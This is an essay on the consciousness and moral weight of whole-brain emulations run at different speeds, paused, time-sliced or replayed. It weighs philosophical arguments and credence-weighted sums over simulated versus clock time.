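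Most patients survive, but longer arrests are riskier. Lars Svensson and colleagues reported in 1993 that about 7% of 656 patients had strokes. Strokes became more common when the arrest lasted over 40 minutes, and deaths rose markedly after 65 minutes. Findings on thinking and memory after shorter arrests are mixed. David Reich and colleagues found in 1999 that arrests of 25 minutes or more predicted poorer memory and fine movement after the operation. In 2009, Percy and colleagues tested patients with mentally demanding jobs and found no loss they could attribute to the arrest.

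People can keep their memories, skills and personality through half an hour without detectable brain rhythms. All three must depend on structures that persist, such as the connections between neurons, because the ongoing activity stops and the brain has to restart it. A complete checkpoint also preserves the activity, so the emulated person resumes in the middle of a thought.

These cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when a pause interrupts a moment of experience. Anaesthetists make the patients unconscious before cooling begins, and cooling usually takes at least several minutes, so there is no experience to interrupt when the EEG goes flat. A flat EEG also doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped. The cold brain's chemistry continues slowly and damage accumulates, so surgeons have a time limit, whereas an emulation can stay paused for as long as its storage lasts.

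Even when blood flow to the brain stops suddenly, consciousness fades over many gamma cycles. In experiments that Ralph Rossen and colleagues published in 1943, an inflatable cuff around the neck cut off the blood supply to volunteers' brains. They generally lost consciousness within about 5 to 10 seconds, which is enough time for 200 to 400 gamma cycles. Nobody has stopped a living brain between two spikes and restarted it from the same state, so evidence from patients bears only on survival across a long interruption.

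### From pauses to playback

Run E loses only its continuity in clock time. Philosophers and novelists have imagined cases in which an emulation also loses the causal connections between its parts, or its ability to respond differently to a different input.

| Case | Continuous on the clock? | Do earlier states cause later ones? | Would it respond to a different input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation, stopped for a year | No | Yes | Yes, while running |
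| Two emulations sharing a processor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scattered neurons with working links | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scattered neurons with recorded inputs, run at different times | No | Only within each piece | Only within each piece |
| Saved states written out of order | No | No | No |
| Recorded spikes played back on time | Yes | No | No |

### Two minds on one processor

Suppose run D's processor alternates between two emulated people, Anna and Ben, computing one step for each in turn. A step still takes a second, so each person runs at k = 1/20,000. Anna's Y region fires 40 seconds after her X region, and the machine computes 20 steps of Ben's brain during that time. If Anna had her own processor, the delay would be 20 seconds.

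According to Campero and colleagues, Shiller asks how this interweaving affects experience. The two experiences might merge, a single subject might have coherent slices of each in turn, or the result might be an incoherent blend. Shiller uses ideas from the philosophy of personal identity to develop two positions. One is that many minds can be interwoven in a single cluster of processors, and the other is that the cluster has at most one mind. He considers both coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

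The best argument for two minds is that Anna and Ben don't affect each other. If an operator changed one of Ben's spikes, all of Anna's would stay the same, because the program keeps their states in separate parts of memory. A blended experience would have to combine events that don't influence each other, and neither person would ever mention it.

That argument needs causal connection, because timing alone won't separate the two. Suppose Anna sees a face while Ben hears a bell. A window of clock time that covers one step from each contains an ingredient of both experiences. Bennett's Arpeggio postulate requires only that each ingredient occur somewhere in the window, so it allows a moment that combines Anna's face with Ben's bell. Bennett's further requirement, that the ingredients influence one another, rules this out.

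The length of the turns is a problem for anyone who thinks the shared machine produces only one mind. If Anna and Ben had the machine for a year each, their runs would look like two emulations with long pauses. The operator could shorten the turns to a minute, then to a single step. A graphics processor could eliminate the turns by applying the same instruction to both sets of numbers at once. Someone who accepts two minds when the turns last a year but only one when they last a step has to explain why shortening the turns removes a mind.

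Companies already share processors in this way when they run chatbots. A post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities explains that dedicating a machine to each customer would be wasteful, because it would sit idle between messages. Each processor therefore works on many customers' requests almost simultaneously, and the next message in a conversation may go to different hardware. The post compares the service to an agency of identical writers, any of whom may write the next line of your script, and each of whom may add ten words to other people's scripts for every word added to yours. The post argues from these facts against thinking of a chatbot as a single lasting conversation partner. These facts don't show that chatbots are conscious.

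The same facts would matter for an emulation if a mind needs its own hardware. Shiller (2026) introduces the word "enbrainment" in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* for the degree to which an algorithm's major parts have dedicated hardware. A highly enbrained system uses the same components for the same functions from moment to moment, gives no component many very different functions, and shares no components with other systems.

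Shiller illustrates the difference with two machines. A circuit built to mine Bitcoin has separate parts for separate stages of one calculation. The hardware behind RANDOM.ORG, which turns atmospheric noise into random numbers, also does one job consistently, but it serves lotteries, games and researchers, so it isn't dedicated to any one system.

By these criteria, run B, with a circuit for each neuron, is the most enbrained of the examples, and run D is the least. Anna loses what exclusivity she had when her processor also computes Ben. If an operator restarts run E on a different cluster, enbrainment falls again, although the simulated spikes don't change.

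It is unclear how much weight this deserves. Shiller thinks enbrainment may help explain when a physical system really implements an algorithm, and may matter to personal identity. He starts from human brains, which he considers relatively enbrained, though he acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute how specialised brain regions are. He imagines an outside project using the idle neural circuits of sleeping volunteers, and finds it hard to say whether this would create a combined mind.

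The stricter conditions that Dung and Kersten criticise come from Shiller's earlier paper *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024). Someone who rejects time-slicing on any of these grounds objects to shared hardware, so the objection would apply however quickly the processor switched and however well it preserved the timing.

### Neurons scattered in space and time

In Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981), a man has a disease that will destroy all of his body except his brain. Scientists keep the brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him experiences. After an accident splits it in two, they keep the halves in separate places and connect them so that each still receives the other's signals. Then they realise that a device attached to each half could supply the same signals without any connection. They go on dividing the brain until each neuron has its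 own bath and device, in laboratories all over the world, and start to doubt whether even the timing matters.

As long as the connections work, distance matters only because signals take time. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. An emulation at k = 1 with regions on different continents couldn't keep Y within 2 ms of X, but in run C the same 2 ms lag gives a message 100 ms of clock time to arrive. A slow emulation can therefore be spread over a greater distance than a fast one without losing any of its causal structure.

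The devices take away much more. To do the same with the running example, an operator would first run the whole emulation and record the spikes that pass between X and Y. The operator would then run X alone for a simulated second, with the recording supplying Y's spikes. A year later, the operator would run Y alone with the recorded spikes from X. Every neuron would fire at the correct simulated time, and its own equations would still determine its response. But changing one of X's spikes would no longer affect Y.

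None of the usual measures of synchrony would reveal the loss. In simulated time, the phase-locking value between X and Y is still 1. If the assessor lined up the two clock-time recordings by subtracting the year, the value would also be 1 in clock time. These measures compare the timing of two signals, so they give the same result whether X drives Y or a file drives each of them.

Zuboff's character Cassander argues that if neurons can make up an experience without being near each other, connected or synchronised, then the neurons firing in people's heads all over the world already supply the parts for every possible experience. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd must restore at least one of those conditions. Requiring causal connection excludes the accidental combinations but still allows run E, because X's spike affects Y through the stored state however long the operator waits.

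### States computed out of order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham experiments on a software copy of himself. The copy counts aloud while its moments are computed in larger jumps, in the wrong order and on computers scattered around the world, and it notices no difference. Durham comes to believe in the "dust theory", that a conscious mind can assemble itself from any suitable states, wherever and whenever they occur. Egan has said on his website that he doesn't take the theory very seriously, because the universe we see is too orderly for it.

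Changing the order of an emulation's computations is harmless within the short interval between a cluster's exchanges of spikes. Over longer intervals, the order matters because the equations calculate each state from earlier ones. To write step 500 before step 400, the operator generally needs a record of an earlier run, and the machine then only copies the recorded states.

Parallel-in-time methods are a partial exception, because they compute later states before finishing the earlier ones. They make a rough guess at the whole simulated history, refine many stretches of it at the same time, and then correct each stretch to fit the one before. Because the corrections pass from earlier stretches to later ones, the final version of each state still depends on its simulated past. These methods tend to work poorly for systems in which small errors grow quickly, which may include detailed brain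 models.

The retentional account has an awkward consequence when the machine only copies saved states in a shuffled order. Each state contains traces of its recent past, so if a single state is enough for an experience, every copied state should produce one, and the person would seem to live through the steps in their proper order. On the same assumption, a single state written once and then deleted would be enough for a moment that seemed to have a past.

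A supporter can avoid this by requiring that the past actually cause the retention, just as a real memory, unlike a false one, is caused by the event remembered. The original run meets that requirement. The shuffled copy seems to fail it, because state 400 affects neither state 401 nor anything else in the sequence. Someone defending the copy could trace the cause back through the saved file to the original run, but a file that only preserves an old state seems an unlikely source of new experience. Extensional accounts can exclude the shuffled copy more directly, because its parts don't occur in the order of the events it is supposed to present.

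### Recorded spikes with perfect timing

Shuffling removes both correct timing and causal connection. A thought experiment by Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, keeps the timing but removes the connections. It updates Zuboff's story with methods extrapolated from laboratory ones.

Researchers record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then attach electrodes to all her neurons and play the recording back. The electrodes act as voltage clamps, which inject whatever current is needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. Every neuron fires exactly when it did before, and she presses the button again, but signals from other neurons no longer make any difference because the clamps override them.

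Replay already works on a small scale. When researchers replayed a recorded spike in one neuron at the squid's giant synapse, the next neuron responded almost exactly as it had originally.

If the woman still sees green, Gidon and colleagues ask, what would change if light-sensitive proteins blocked all the synapses in her brain? The spikes would stay the same, because the clamps already override the synapses. Finally, surgeons cut out the visual cortex and move it away while the playback continues. If that makes no difference either, the surgeons can keep cutting until single neurons are scattered across the world with their spike timing unchanged.

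Gidon and colleagues then ask at what point consciousness would end under each theory. Under integrated information theory, it ends as soon as the playback begins, because the neurons no longer affect one another. Under theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field, experience can continue until the surgeons move the visual cortex, which changes the field. Gidon and colleagues find nothing in Crick and Koch's theory that rules out consciousness in a scattered brain, since its neurons fire as the theory requires. They reach the same conclusion about Victor Lamme's theory, which links consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, because the playback reproduces all the firing that the feedback caused.

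A defender of these theories could add that neurons must cause one another's activity. Gidon and colleagues ask whether there is any reason to add this besides avoiding scattered minds. Synchrony theories have one, because their main argument for relative timing, which supports accepting slow runs, also counts against playback. That argument relied on receiving neurons that detect synchrony, and during playback no neuron detects anything. A neuron fires because its electrode makes it fire, and it would fire even if X and Y were silent.

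Someone who thinks that synchrony matters apart from its effects can accept playback, but needs a different argument to defend run C.

Gidon and colleagues argue that if researchers recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would still pump blood, and they ask why a brain should be different. One answer is that pumping depends only on what the cells do, whereas experience may also depend on what causes them to do it. The comparison doesn't show whether experience depends on those causes.

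Whether replayed brain activity is conscious matters for animal experiments and artificial sight. Replaying the brain activity of an animal in agony would be cruel if the replay is conscious, and equivalent to deep anaesthesia if it isn't. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see simple shapes. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes would improve this sight only up to a point. Beyond that, it would get worse because the device, rather than other neurons, would control too much of the brain's activity.

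### The capacity to respond otherwise

Playback also leaves the brain unable to respond to different input. If the light turned red during the playback, the woman would still press the button for green. Campero and colleagues explain that computing, as usually defined, requires this capacity to respond differently. A device that prints 9 when someone enters 3 × 3 has multiplied only if it could also give the right answers for other numbers. A film of someone's life, an example they take from Colin Klein, goes through a sequence of states without computing anything.

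But experience seems to depend on what a brain actually does, and these capacities concern what it would have done. Klein points out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would have occurred, so blocking neurons that weren't going to fire shouldn't make a difference. Under integrated information theory it should, because the theory counts what inactive neurons could do.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same three researchers as the playback experiment, develops the argument with simulations of neural activity. Gidon and colleagues identify a special case in which the replay doesn't alter the ongoing activity, yet still removes the capacity to respond otherwise. A voltage clamp can do this because it injects current only when the neuron's voltage differs from the recording. If the same brain responded to the same stimulus in exactly the same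 way, the clamp would inject no current, but had the stimulus changed, it would have forced the neuron back to the recorded activity.

In an emulation, a monitoring program could do the same job by comparing each newly computed state with a saved one and overwriting any that differed. As long as the input stayed the same, it would never overwrite anything, and the emulation's own equations would produce every spike. A functionalist who defines a computation by its responses to all possible inputs must say that the monitor has changed what the emulation computes, and perhaps ended the person's experience, even though it never overwrote a state. Gidon and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation.

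A functionalist could avoid the problem by requiring that each state actually cause the next and dropping the condition about other inputs. The monitored run would then pass, because its neurons still drive one another, while a plain playback would fail. But it is hard to say what makes one state cause the next without mentioning what would have happened otherwise. One reply is to ignore the monitor and ask what the neurons would do if nothing interfered with them.

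An assessor can't tell a real run from a playback by looking at a log of spike times, because both can show a phase-locking value of 1, a correct gamma frequency and no gaps. A simulated version of the magnetic pulse used to measure PCI would show a difference. In run C the pulse would spread through the emulated brain, while a playback would continue unchanged. The monitored run would also fail this test, because the program would erase the pulse's effects, even though its equations had been producing the spikes until then. To tell the monitored run from a playback, the assessor has to read the program and check whether it calculated each state or copied it from a file.

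A simulator might also use copying to save time in an ordinary run, by storing the response of a group of neurons and reusing it whenever the same inputs and starting state recur. If the program reuses a response only when the match is exact, and otherwise calculates a new one, the emulation would still respond differently if its inputs or state were different. But on the steps where a stored response replaces the neurons' activity, a theory that requires neurons to influence one another at every step would still count those steps as playback.

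## Deciding how long an experience lasts and how much it counts

An assessor who concludes that a run may be conscious still has to work out how much experience it contains. Suppose the emulated person has a steady headache throughout each run, and each run takes one hour of clock time. In simulated time, the headache lasts one hour in run A, 1,000 hours in run B, 72 seconds in run C and 0.36 seconds in run D. Anyone who can stop the headache in only one of these runs needs to know whether to compare them by simulated time or clock time.

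### What the person's reports can show

In a closed simulated world, the person makes the same reports at every speed. After a simulated hour of headache, they say it lasted an hour, even in run B, which completes that hour in 3.6 seconds of clock time. This is the simplest reason to think that subjective duration follows simulated time.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft thesis in bioethics, gives another. Suppose a visitor talks to a conscious simulation slowed to half speed. If the simulated brain slowed down but the experience it produces didn't, the simulated person could experience the conversation before it took place. The thesis makes the same point about a living person under a slow-motion spell, so the argument doesn't depend on whether computers can be conscious.

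That argument is convincing about when an experience happens. Run C takes 50 clock hours to compute a simulated hour of headache, so the headache must extend over those 50 hours. But the argument doesn't settle whether those hours contain one hour's worth of headache or fifty.

Identical reports at different speeds can't show whether the experience feels equally long. If slowing the machine somehow made an hour-long headache feel longer, the emulated person would still say it lasted an hour, and they would say the same if they felt nothing.

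Reports can also mislead about what someone went through. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus false memories of five earlier minutes of it. Both sufferers would say the same thing at the end, but the second had much less pain. The thesis has a similar example set in an arcade. One player's brain runs so fast that they live through decades in a few minutes. Another lives through only a few minutes but has false memories of decades, so both would give the same account afterwards.

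An assessor could tell these two players apart from a log, because the machine computed decades of neural activity for only one of them. An assessor could also confirm from a log of run B that the machine computed the whole hour of headache and not just a memory of it, but couldn't learn from the log how that hour felt.

### What fixes felt duration

Mogensen separates judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, which is part of the experience. Someone who has six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. The two kinds of duration can also vary independently in experiments. Mogensen cites work by Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues in which people's sense that time was passing quickly or slowly had no relation to their estimates of how long sounds lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute. Over longer periods, the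 two were related.

Ian Phillips argues that we experience the duration of outside events relative to our own thoughts, which we are also aware of. An event feels long when an unusual amount of thinking accompanies it. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but to the student it seemed like five minutes. On Phillips's account, the stop felt long because the student's thoughts had sped up relative to the car.

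In a closed run, the thoughts and the surroundings change speed together, so a simulated hour feels like an ordinary hour. If the emulation watches the outside world through a camera, its thoughts and what it sees no longer change speed together. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine an emulation at k = 1000 that finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while watching a coffee mug fall.

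Applying Phillips's account to different minds requires a way to compare amounts of thinking. Mogensen cites the philosopher Geoffrey Lee's worry that there may be no natural unit for this, and reports that Lee also rejects several theories that tie felt duration to the density of information processing. Without a unit, it would be very hard to compare a person with a bird. The problem matters much less for two runs of one emulation, because they contain the same thoughts and an assessor can match them one to one.

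Carla Merino-Rajme thinks experience comes in discrete frames, each of which feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer when it takes up more frames. Mogensen describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues that supports the idea of frames. People watched a stream of vertical lines, some of them offset to one side. Two opposite offsets cancelled out if they came within 450 ms. But when offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. The brain seems to have combined everything in one window and then begun another.

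Some researchers link these frames to the alpha rhythm (8–12 Hz). If each cycle of a 10 Hz rhythm were one frame, a simulated second would contain ten frames at any speed, so felt duration would again follow simulated time. Run B would produce 10,000 frames per second of clock time, and run C would produce one every five seconds.

Giovanna Mioni and colleagues found some experimental support for the link when they used a weak current to speed up or slow down people's alpha rhythms, which changed their judgements of duration. But they altered only one rhythm, whereas the speed factor changes the speed of the whole emulation. The thesis argues that extra frames without faster thought would make experience more finely detailed, not longer.

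Both theories therefore support using simulated time when the speed changes uniformly. Someone who believes that an experience must last as many physical seconds as it seems to would disagree, but would also have to deny that most fast and slow runs faithfully copy the original experience.

### The case for counting subjective time

How long an experience feels and how much it matters are different questions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky connect them with their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which they state without arguing for it. Under this principle, where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

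They give the example of an emulated person whom a court sentences to four years in prison. At k = 1000, four clock years would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would take about a day and a half of clock time. At run C's speed, four clock years would feel like a month, and four subjective years would take two centuries. Pain raises the same problem. If the principle is right, each second's delay in treating a person in run B adds nearly 17 minutes to their suffering.

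Jason Schukraft, in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, defends subjective time by comparing duration with intensity. The same electric shock can hurt one animal more than another, and the amount of pain matters, not the voltage. He thinks we should treat duration the same way and measure an experience by its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. He estimates that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He puts the range across the whole animal kingdom at no more than a factor of 100, far smaller than the factor of ten million between runs B and D.

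The comparison with intensity is less helpful than it looks, because the voltage of a shock describes the stimulus and so corresponds to how long the stimulus lasts. If someone touches a hot stove for a second and the burn hurts for an hour, the hour matters more than the second, but that hour is the duration of the pain itself, and a clock can measure it.

Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues more directly, from the principle that two experiences have the same value if they are exactly alike for the people who have them. Five minutes of pain at one subjective rate can feel exactly like ten minutes at another, in which case they are equally bad. A defender of clock time will say that the ten minutes contain more pain. The post's reply is that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the subjective rate differs. That is a fair reply, but the principle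 already assumes that clock time makes no difference to an experience's value.

### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen argues that felt duration doesn't matter in itself. He takes the best theories of what felt duration is and asks whether anyone would care about what they describe.

He starts with the speed of thought. Racing thoughts can make a pain more intense, and so worse, by drawing attention to it or feeding fears about it. But if the intensity stays the same, he sees no reason why a pain should be worse because the sufferer's thoughts move quickly relative to outside events.

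The thesis replies that people mistakenly picture an ordinary person whose mind is racing, when in a fast emulation every process speeds up, including those that do the perceiving. We find this persuasive for run B. Phillips's theory concerns thoughts that accompany a perception, but run B also speeds up the processing of the pain itself, so Mogensen's intuition about accompanying thoughts doesn't settle how bad that pain is.

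Frames are a more natural unit of pain, since a painful experience with more frames seems to contain more pain. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience could also suffer. Such a mind would have no frames, infinitely many, or a single frame lasting from waking until sleep. If it had a single frame, and the number of frames measured how bad a pain was, eight hours of agony would be no worse than one second.

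He then considers two reasons frames might still matter. Shorter frames could capture peaks of pain that longer ones average out, and some philosophers think badness rises faster than intensity. If badness were the square of intensity, a moment at 8 followed by a moment at 2 would score 68, while two moments at the average of 5 would score 50. But neither is a reason to think a steady pain gets worse with more frames, and speeding up an emulation doesn't reveal new peaks.

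Alternatively, pain might come in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them. If more bursts of the same length fitted into each second, they would fill more of the clock time. For bursts of length x and gaps of length y, closing the gaps could make the pain worse by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

With bursts and gaps of 50 ms each, the limit is a factor of 2. For a pain to be a thousand times worse, ordinary pain would have to fill only a thousandth of the time it seems to fill. Mogensen also points out that this explanation really measures pain by clock time. It gives no increase for run B, because the bursts shrink along with the gaps and fill the same share of the hour.

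### The argument from identical simulations

Imagining simulations convinces many people that clock time is irrelevant. In Mogensen's version, probes record all the neural activity in the life of a woman, Simone, and after her death people simulate that life several times. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour. If Simone lived to 80, finishing in an hour would require a k of about 700,000. Her experiences seem to be the same each time, so it is natural to think each life contains the same amount of pleasure and pain.

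One defence of that thought is that Simone couldn't tell the runs apart. Mogensen replies that we can't compare two experiences moment by moment until we decide which moments correspond. If we match them by clock time, the runs differ enormously, and if we match them by subjective time, we assume what we wanted to prove. Allowing any one-to-one matching makes the test too easy to pass. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and another that feels the same pain for two. We can match each time t in the first with 2t in the second, and neither mind could tell the matched moments apart, yet the two-second pain seems worse.

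The example shows that indistinguishable experiences can differ in value, but it doesn't show that clock time makes the difference. Suppose both minds are emulations. If the two-second pain takes twice as many simulated steps, someone who counts simulated time will agree that it is worse. If it takes the same steps at half the speed, whether it is worse is the point in dispute.

Another defence is that every run of Simone's life carries out the same computation. The steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, have no duration. If minds are computations of this kind, how long a run takes should make no difference to the mind or to how good its life is.

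Mogensen thinks this is a mistake, because a model can omit timing even if timing matters to minds. Critics of computational theories have long complained that Turing machines leave out time. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued in 1995 that an adequate account of cognition must describe both which processes occur and how they unfold in real time. Defenders of computational theories, including Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini, replied that one can add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation, and didn't claim that timing is irrelevant. Conscious experience also unfolds in time, so Mogensen concludes that we should presume a timeless model of it to be incomplete.

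So someone can accept that consciousness is computation and still think that a slower run contains more pain. Mogensen's argument removes one reason for ignoring clock time without giving a reason to count it. A defender of clock time would still need to identify some feature of experience that the computation doesn't explain. The person's testimony can't be evidence of such a feature, since it is the same at every speed.

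In *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) takes the opposite view from Mogensen. In the online discussion that followed, he said that if a "happiness algorithm" has 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. Pablo Stafforini described a fast run as denser, with the same quantity of pain in less time. Mogensen's challenge is to explain why steps are the right thing to count, and neither of them does so.

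### Two brains and a spaceship

One can argue for simulated time without appealing to computation. Suppose two identical living brains go through the same physical events, but every process in one happens twice as fast. Each signal still arrives at the same point in the sequence and has the same effect. It is hard to believe that the slower brain has twice as much pain when nothing else about the pain differs.

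Mogensen's objection applies here too. We call the brains identical because we have described them without their durations, and that doesn't prove that the durations are unimportant. But the example does shift some of the burden of proof to defenders of clock time. They can't dismiss it as a by-product of Turing's model, and they have to accept that the extra pain makes no difference to anything the slower brain does or remembers.

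The thesis tries to explain why subjective time should matter. On what it calls the container view, wellbeing is a quantity in the world, and people are the places where it collects. On the subject view, it matters only because it happens to someone. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at clock time t, the container view most naturally gives a total of

∫ E(t) dt

while the subject view gives

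∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′ is the rate at which the subject's own mental life advances. In an emulation at constant speed, T′ is simply k, so an hour of headache in run B counts a thousand times as much as an hour in run A.

According to the thesis, Mogensen's main worry about this proposal was that it might misidentify the subject. If we are our feelings and not our thoughts, the speed of thought doesn't determine how much of us there is. The thesis responds that if a brain processes a fixed amount of hormone in half the time, we don't say that it processed half as much. Perhaps an experience is likewise an amount that a brain processes, and not a level that we add up second by second. The comparison shows that measuring by the clock is a choice, but it doesn't prove that experience behaves like a hormone.

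Another argument for subjective time comes from special relativity. Observers moving relative to one another can measure different amounts of time between the same two events. One participant in the discussion with Tomasik therefore objected that if clock time mattered, the total amount of pain would depend on the observer.

Mogensen, partly crediting Hilary Greaves, has a good answer to the objection that relativity makes clock time depend on the observer. He uses the proper time of an experience, which is the time that an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer would record. All observers agree about it. Suppose run A takes place on a spaceship moving at 87% of the speed of light. People on the ground calculate that an hour of headache on board takes two hours of their time, but they agree that the ship's clock records one. The speed factor is still 1, because the computer's clock slows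 along with everything else on the ship. However, a computer whose parts moved very quickly relative to one another would have no single proper time.

### Adding up the hours

Suppose an assessor gives a credence of 0.8 to the view that simulated time is the right measure, and 0.2 to clock time. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each view's figure by its credence and add the results. For one clock hour of headache, in hours of ordinary human headache, this gives:

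| Run | Simulated-time view | Clock-time view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 | 800.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0.216 |
| D | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.20008 |

Almost all of the total for run B comes from the simulated-time view. In run C, the average is about 13 minutes, of which 12 come from the clock-time view. With these credences, the two views contribute equally when k = 1/4.

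The total should specify whether it covers simulated hours or clock hours. A simulated hour of headache in run D takes 10,000 clock hours, or almost 14 months, and averages 2,000.8 hours. In run B, a simulated hour averages 0.8002 hours. So although a clock hour of run D counts for very little, a given headache counts for far more in run D than in run B.

This kind of averaging is standard for uncertainty about facts, such as whether felt duration follows simulated time. An assessor may also be unsure whether felt duration is what matters, and averaging is disputed there because theories of value don't come with a common unit. The table assumes that both views assign the same value to an hour of headache at k = 1. If we assume instead that they agree on the value of a clock hour in run B, an ordinary hour is worth 0.001 of that value on the simulated-time view and all of it on the clock-time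 view. The weighted average is 0.2008, so an hour in run B comes out at about five ordinary hours, not 800.

The choice of unit has a similar effect on slow runs. If both views give a clock hour in run C the same value, the average for that run falls from 0.216 to about 0.025 hours, close to the simulated-time figure. Philosophers call this a two-envelope problem, after a puzzle in which a similar calculation seems to favor switching envelopes whichever one you hold. An ordinary human hour seems the best unit, because both views began as accounts of human experience and apply to it without being extended. This is a reason to prefer the table, though not a conclusive one.

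Some people also object that averaging gives too much weight to unlikely views with high stakes. With only 1% credence in simulated time, an hour in run B would still count as 11 hours. One alternative is to act on the most credible view alone, which would count an hour in run B as 1,000 hours and ignore the clock-time view about run D. Another is to imagine representatives of each view bargaining, with influence in proportion to the view's credence. Each representative might then give way on the runs where their view has less at stake.

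All these figures assume that the run is conscious. An assessor who doubts it, perhaps because of theories that require a particular kind of hardware, has to reduce them. It isn't always right to multiply the average by one overall credence, because people who think that physical time matters are often more demanding about hardware as well. Suppose the credence that run D is conscious is 0.5 if the simulated-time view is right and 0.1 if the clock-time view is. Then an hour of run D counts as

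0.8 × 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02004 hours

or 72 seconds. The overall credence that it is conscious is 0.42, and multiplying the average in the table by that would give about five minutes, four times too much.

The clock-time figures may need another correction. An operator can reach k = 1/50 either with a slow processor or with one that computes at normal speed for 20 ms of every second and then stops. If nobody feels anything during the stops, the headache on the second machine is felt for only 72 seconds of each clock hour, and only those seconds should count on the clock-time view. Digital processors also stop between ticks, so a defender of clock time has to say which stops count as part of the headache.

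### One fast run or many slow ones

An operator with enough computing power to run one emulation at k = 1000 could instead run a thousand at k = 1, given enough memory. Both would produce 1,000 hours of simulated life in one clock hour. On the clock-time view, the single fast run contains one hour of experience and the thousand slower runs contain 1,000 hours in total. With the credences used above, the expected totals are 800.2 hours for the fast run and 1,000 for the slower ones. This favours the fast run if the experience will be unpleasant and the slower runs if it will be pleasant.

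Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. If simulated time is what counts, eight million people at run B's speed would have as much experience in each clock hour as eight billion ordinary humans, and might have an equal claim on whatever relieves suffering. If clock time is what counts, an operator could create more happiness with the same computing power by running more people more slowly. At a ten-billionth of normal speed, each person would live through 0.36 microseconds of simulated time in a clock hour, far less than the length of a spike, but would still count as having an hour of happiness.

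The comparison also assumes that a thousand runs contain a thousand people's experiences, which is open to dispute if the runs are exact copies with the same input. Nick Bostrom argues in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though neither person feels anything extra. Otherwise, in a universe large enough to contain every possible brain state, causing pain would never add to the pain that exists. An assessor who agrees with him has to count copies as well as hours. The count may not be a whole number, because Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable parts, or one that is partly duplicated, could contain a fractional number of experiences.

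Even on the simulated-time view, total hours don't show how experience is divided among people. One person who lives for 1,000 hours has time to finish a project or get over a disappointment, which a thousand people with an hour each do not. These outcomes differ in value on any theory in which a good life needs more than pleasant moments.

### Slow retirement

Running an emulation slowly is cheap, up to a point. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how the economist Robin Hanson estimated the slowest speed that would be worth using. Computing costs rise in proportion to speed, but an emulation needs about the same amount of memory at any speed. If c is the cost of computing at normal speed for an hour and m is the cost of an hour's memory, then

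cost per clock hour = ck + m

At high speeds, halving the speed k nearly halves the total cost. When k falls to m/c, computing and memory cost the same, and halving the speed again cuts the total by only a quarter. Hanson expected the slowest emulations to run at about this speed. Using the prices of the time, he estimated it at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

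In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson suggests that emulations could retire to a slow speed when their work is done. At his middle estimate, a single gamma cycle would take about eight years, and an emulation would live through three seconds in a thousand years of clock time. Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds looks a lot like dying. If the society that runs the machines lasts only a thousand years, the retired person loses nearly everything a longer life would have contained.

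On the simulated-time view, slowness harms an emulation by reducing how much life it gets before the hardware fails or the money runs out, not by making any given hour worse. At run C's speed, an emulation lives two years in a century of clock time. A minimum-speed rule would therefore protect people better if it also guaranteed an amount of simulated time by a certain date. People with ties to the outside world need more than that, because at run C's speed a friend outside ages 25 years while they live six months.

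An operator who takes the clock-time view at all seriously should check how a person feels, and treat any pain, before slowing them down. At Hanson's middle speed, one simulated second of toothache would last 317 years by the clock. An operator with a credence of 0.2 in the clock-time view would count that second as about 63 years of ordinary toothache, or somewhat less after allowing for doubts about whether the run is conscious.

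### Pausing someone indefinitely

If the person feels nothing while the machine is stopped, a pause can't be painful, but it can still harm them. A common explanation of why death is bad, associated with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. On the simulated-time view, a pause that ends on schedule doesn't deprive the person of any experience. But they may find afterward that friends have died or that their work no longer matters, and they may have had no say in being paused.

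An indefinite pause is different because nobody has committed to ending it. If the chance of a restart is q and the person had L good years ahead of them, the expected loss is (1 − q)L years. Deletion makes q zero, while saving the file keeps q above zero only as long as the storage survives and someone has the means and a reason to restart the person. If the risk of losing the file is 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century, and the chance of a restart may be much lower. An operator's promise never to delete anyone helps preserve the files, but it does less for the people if the operator sets aside no money to restart them.

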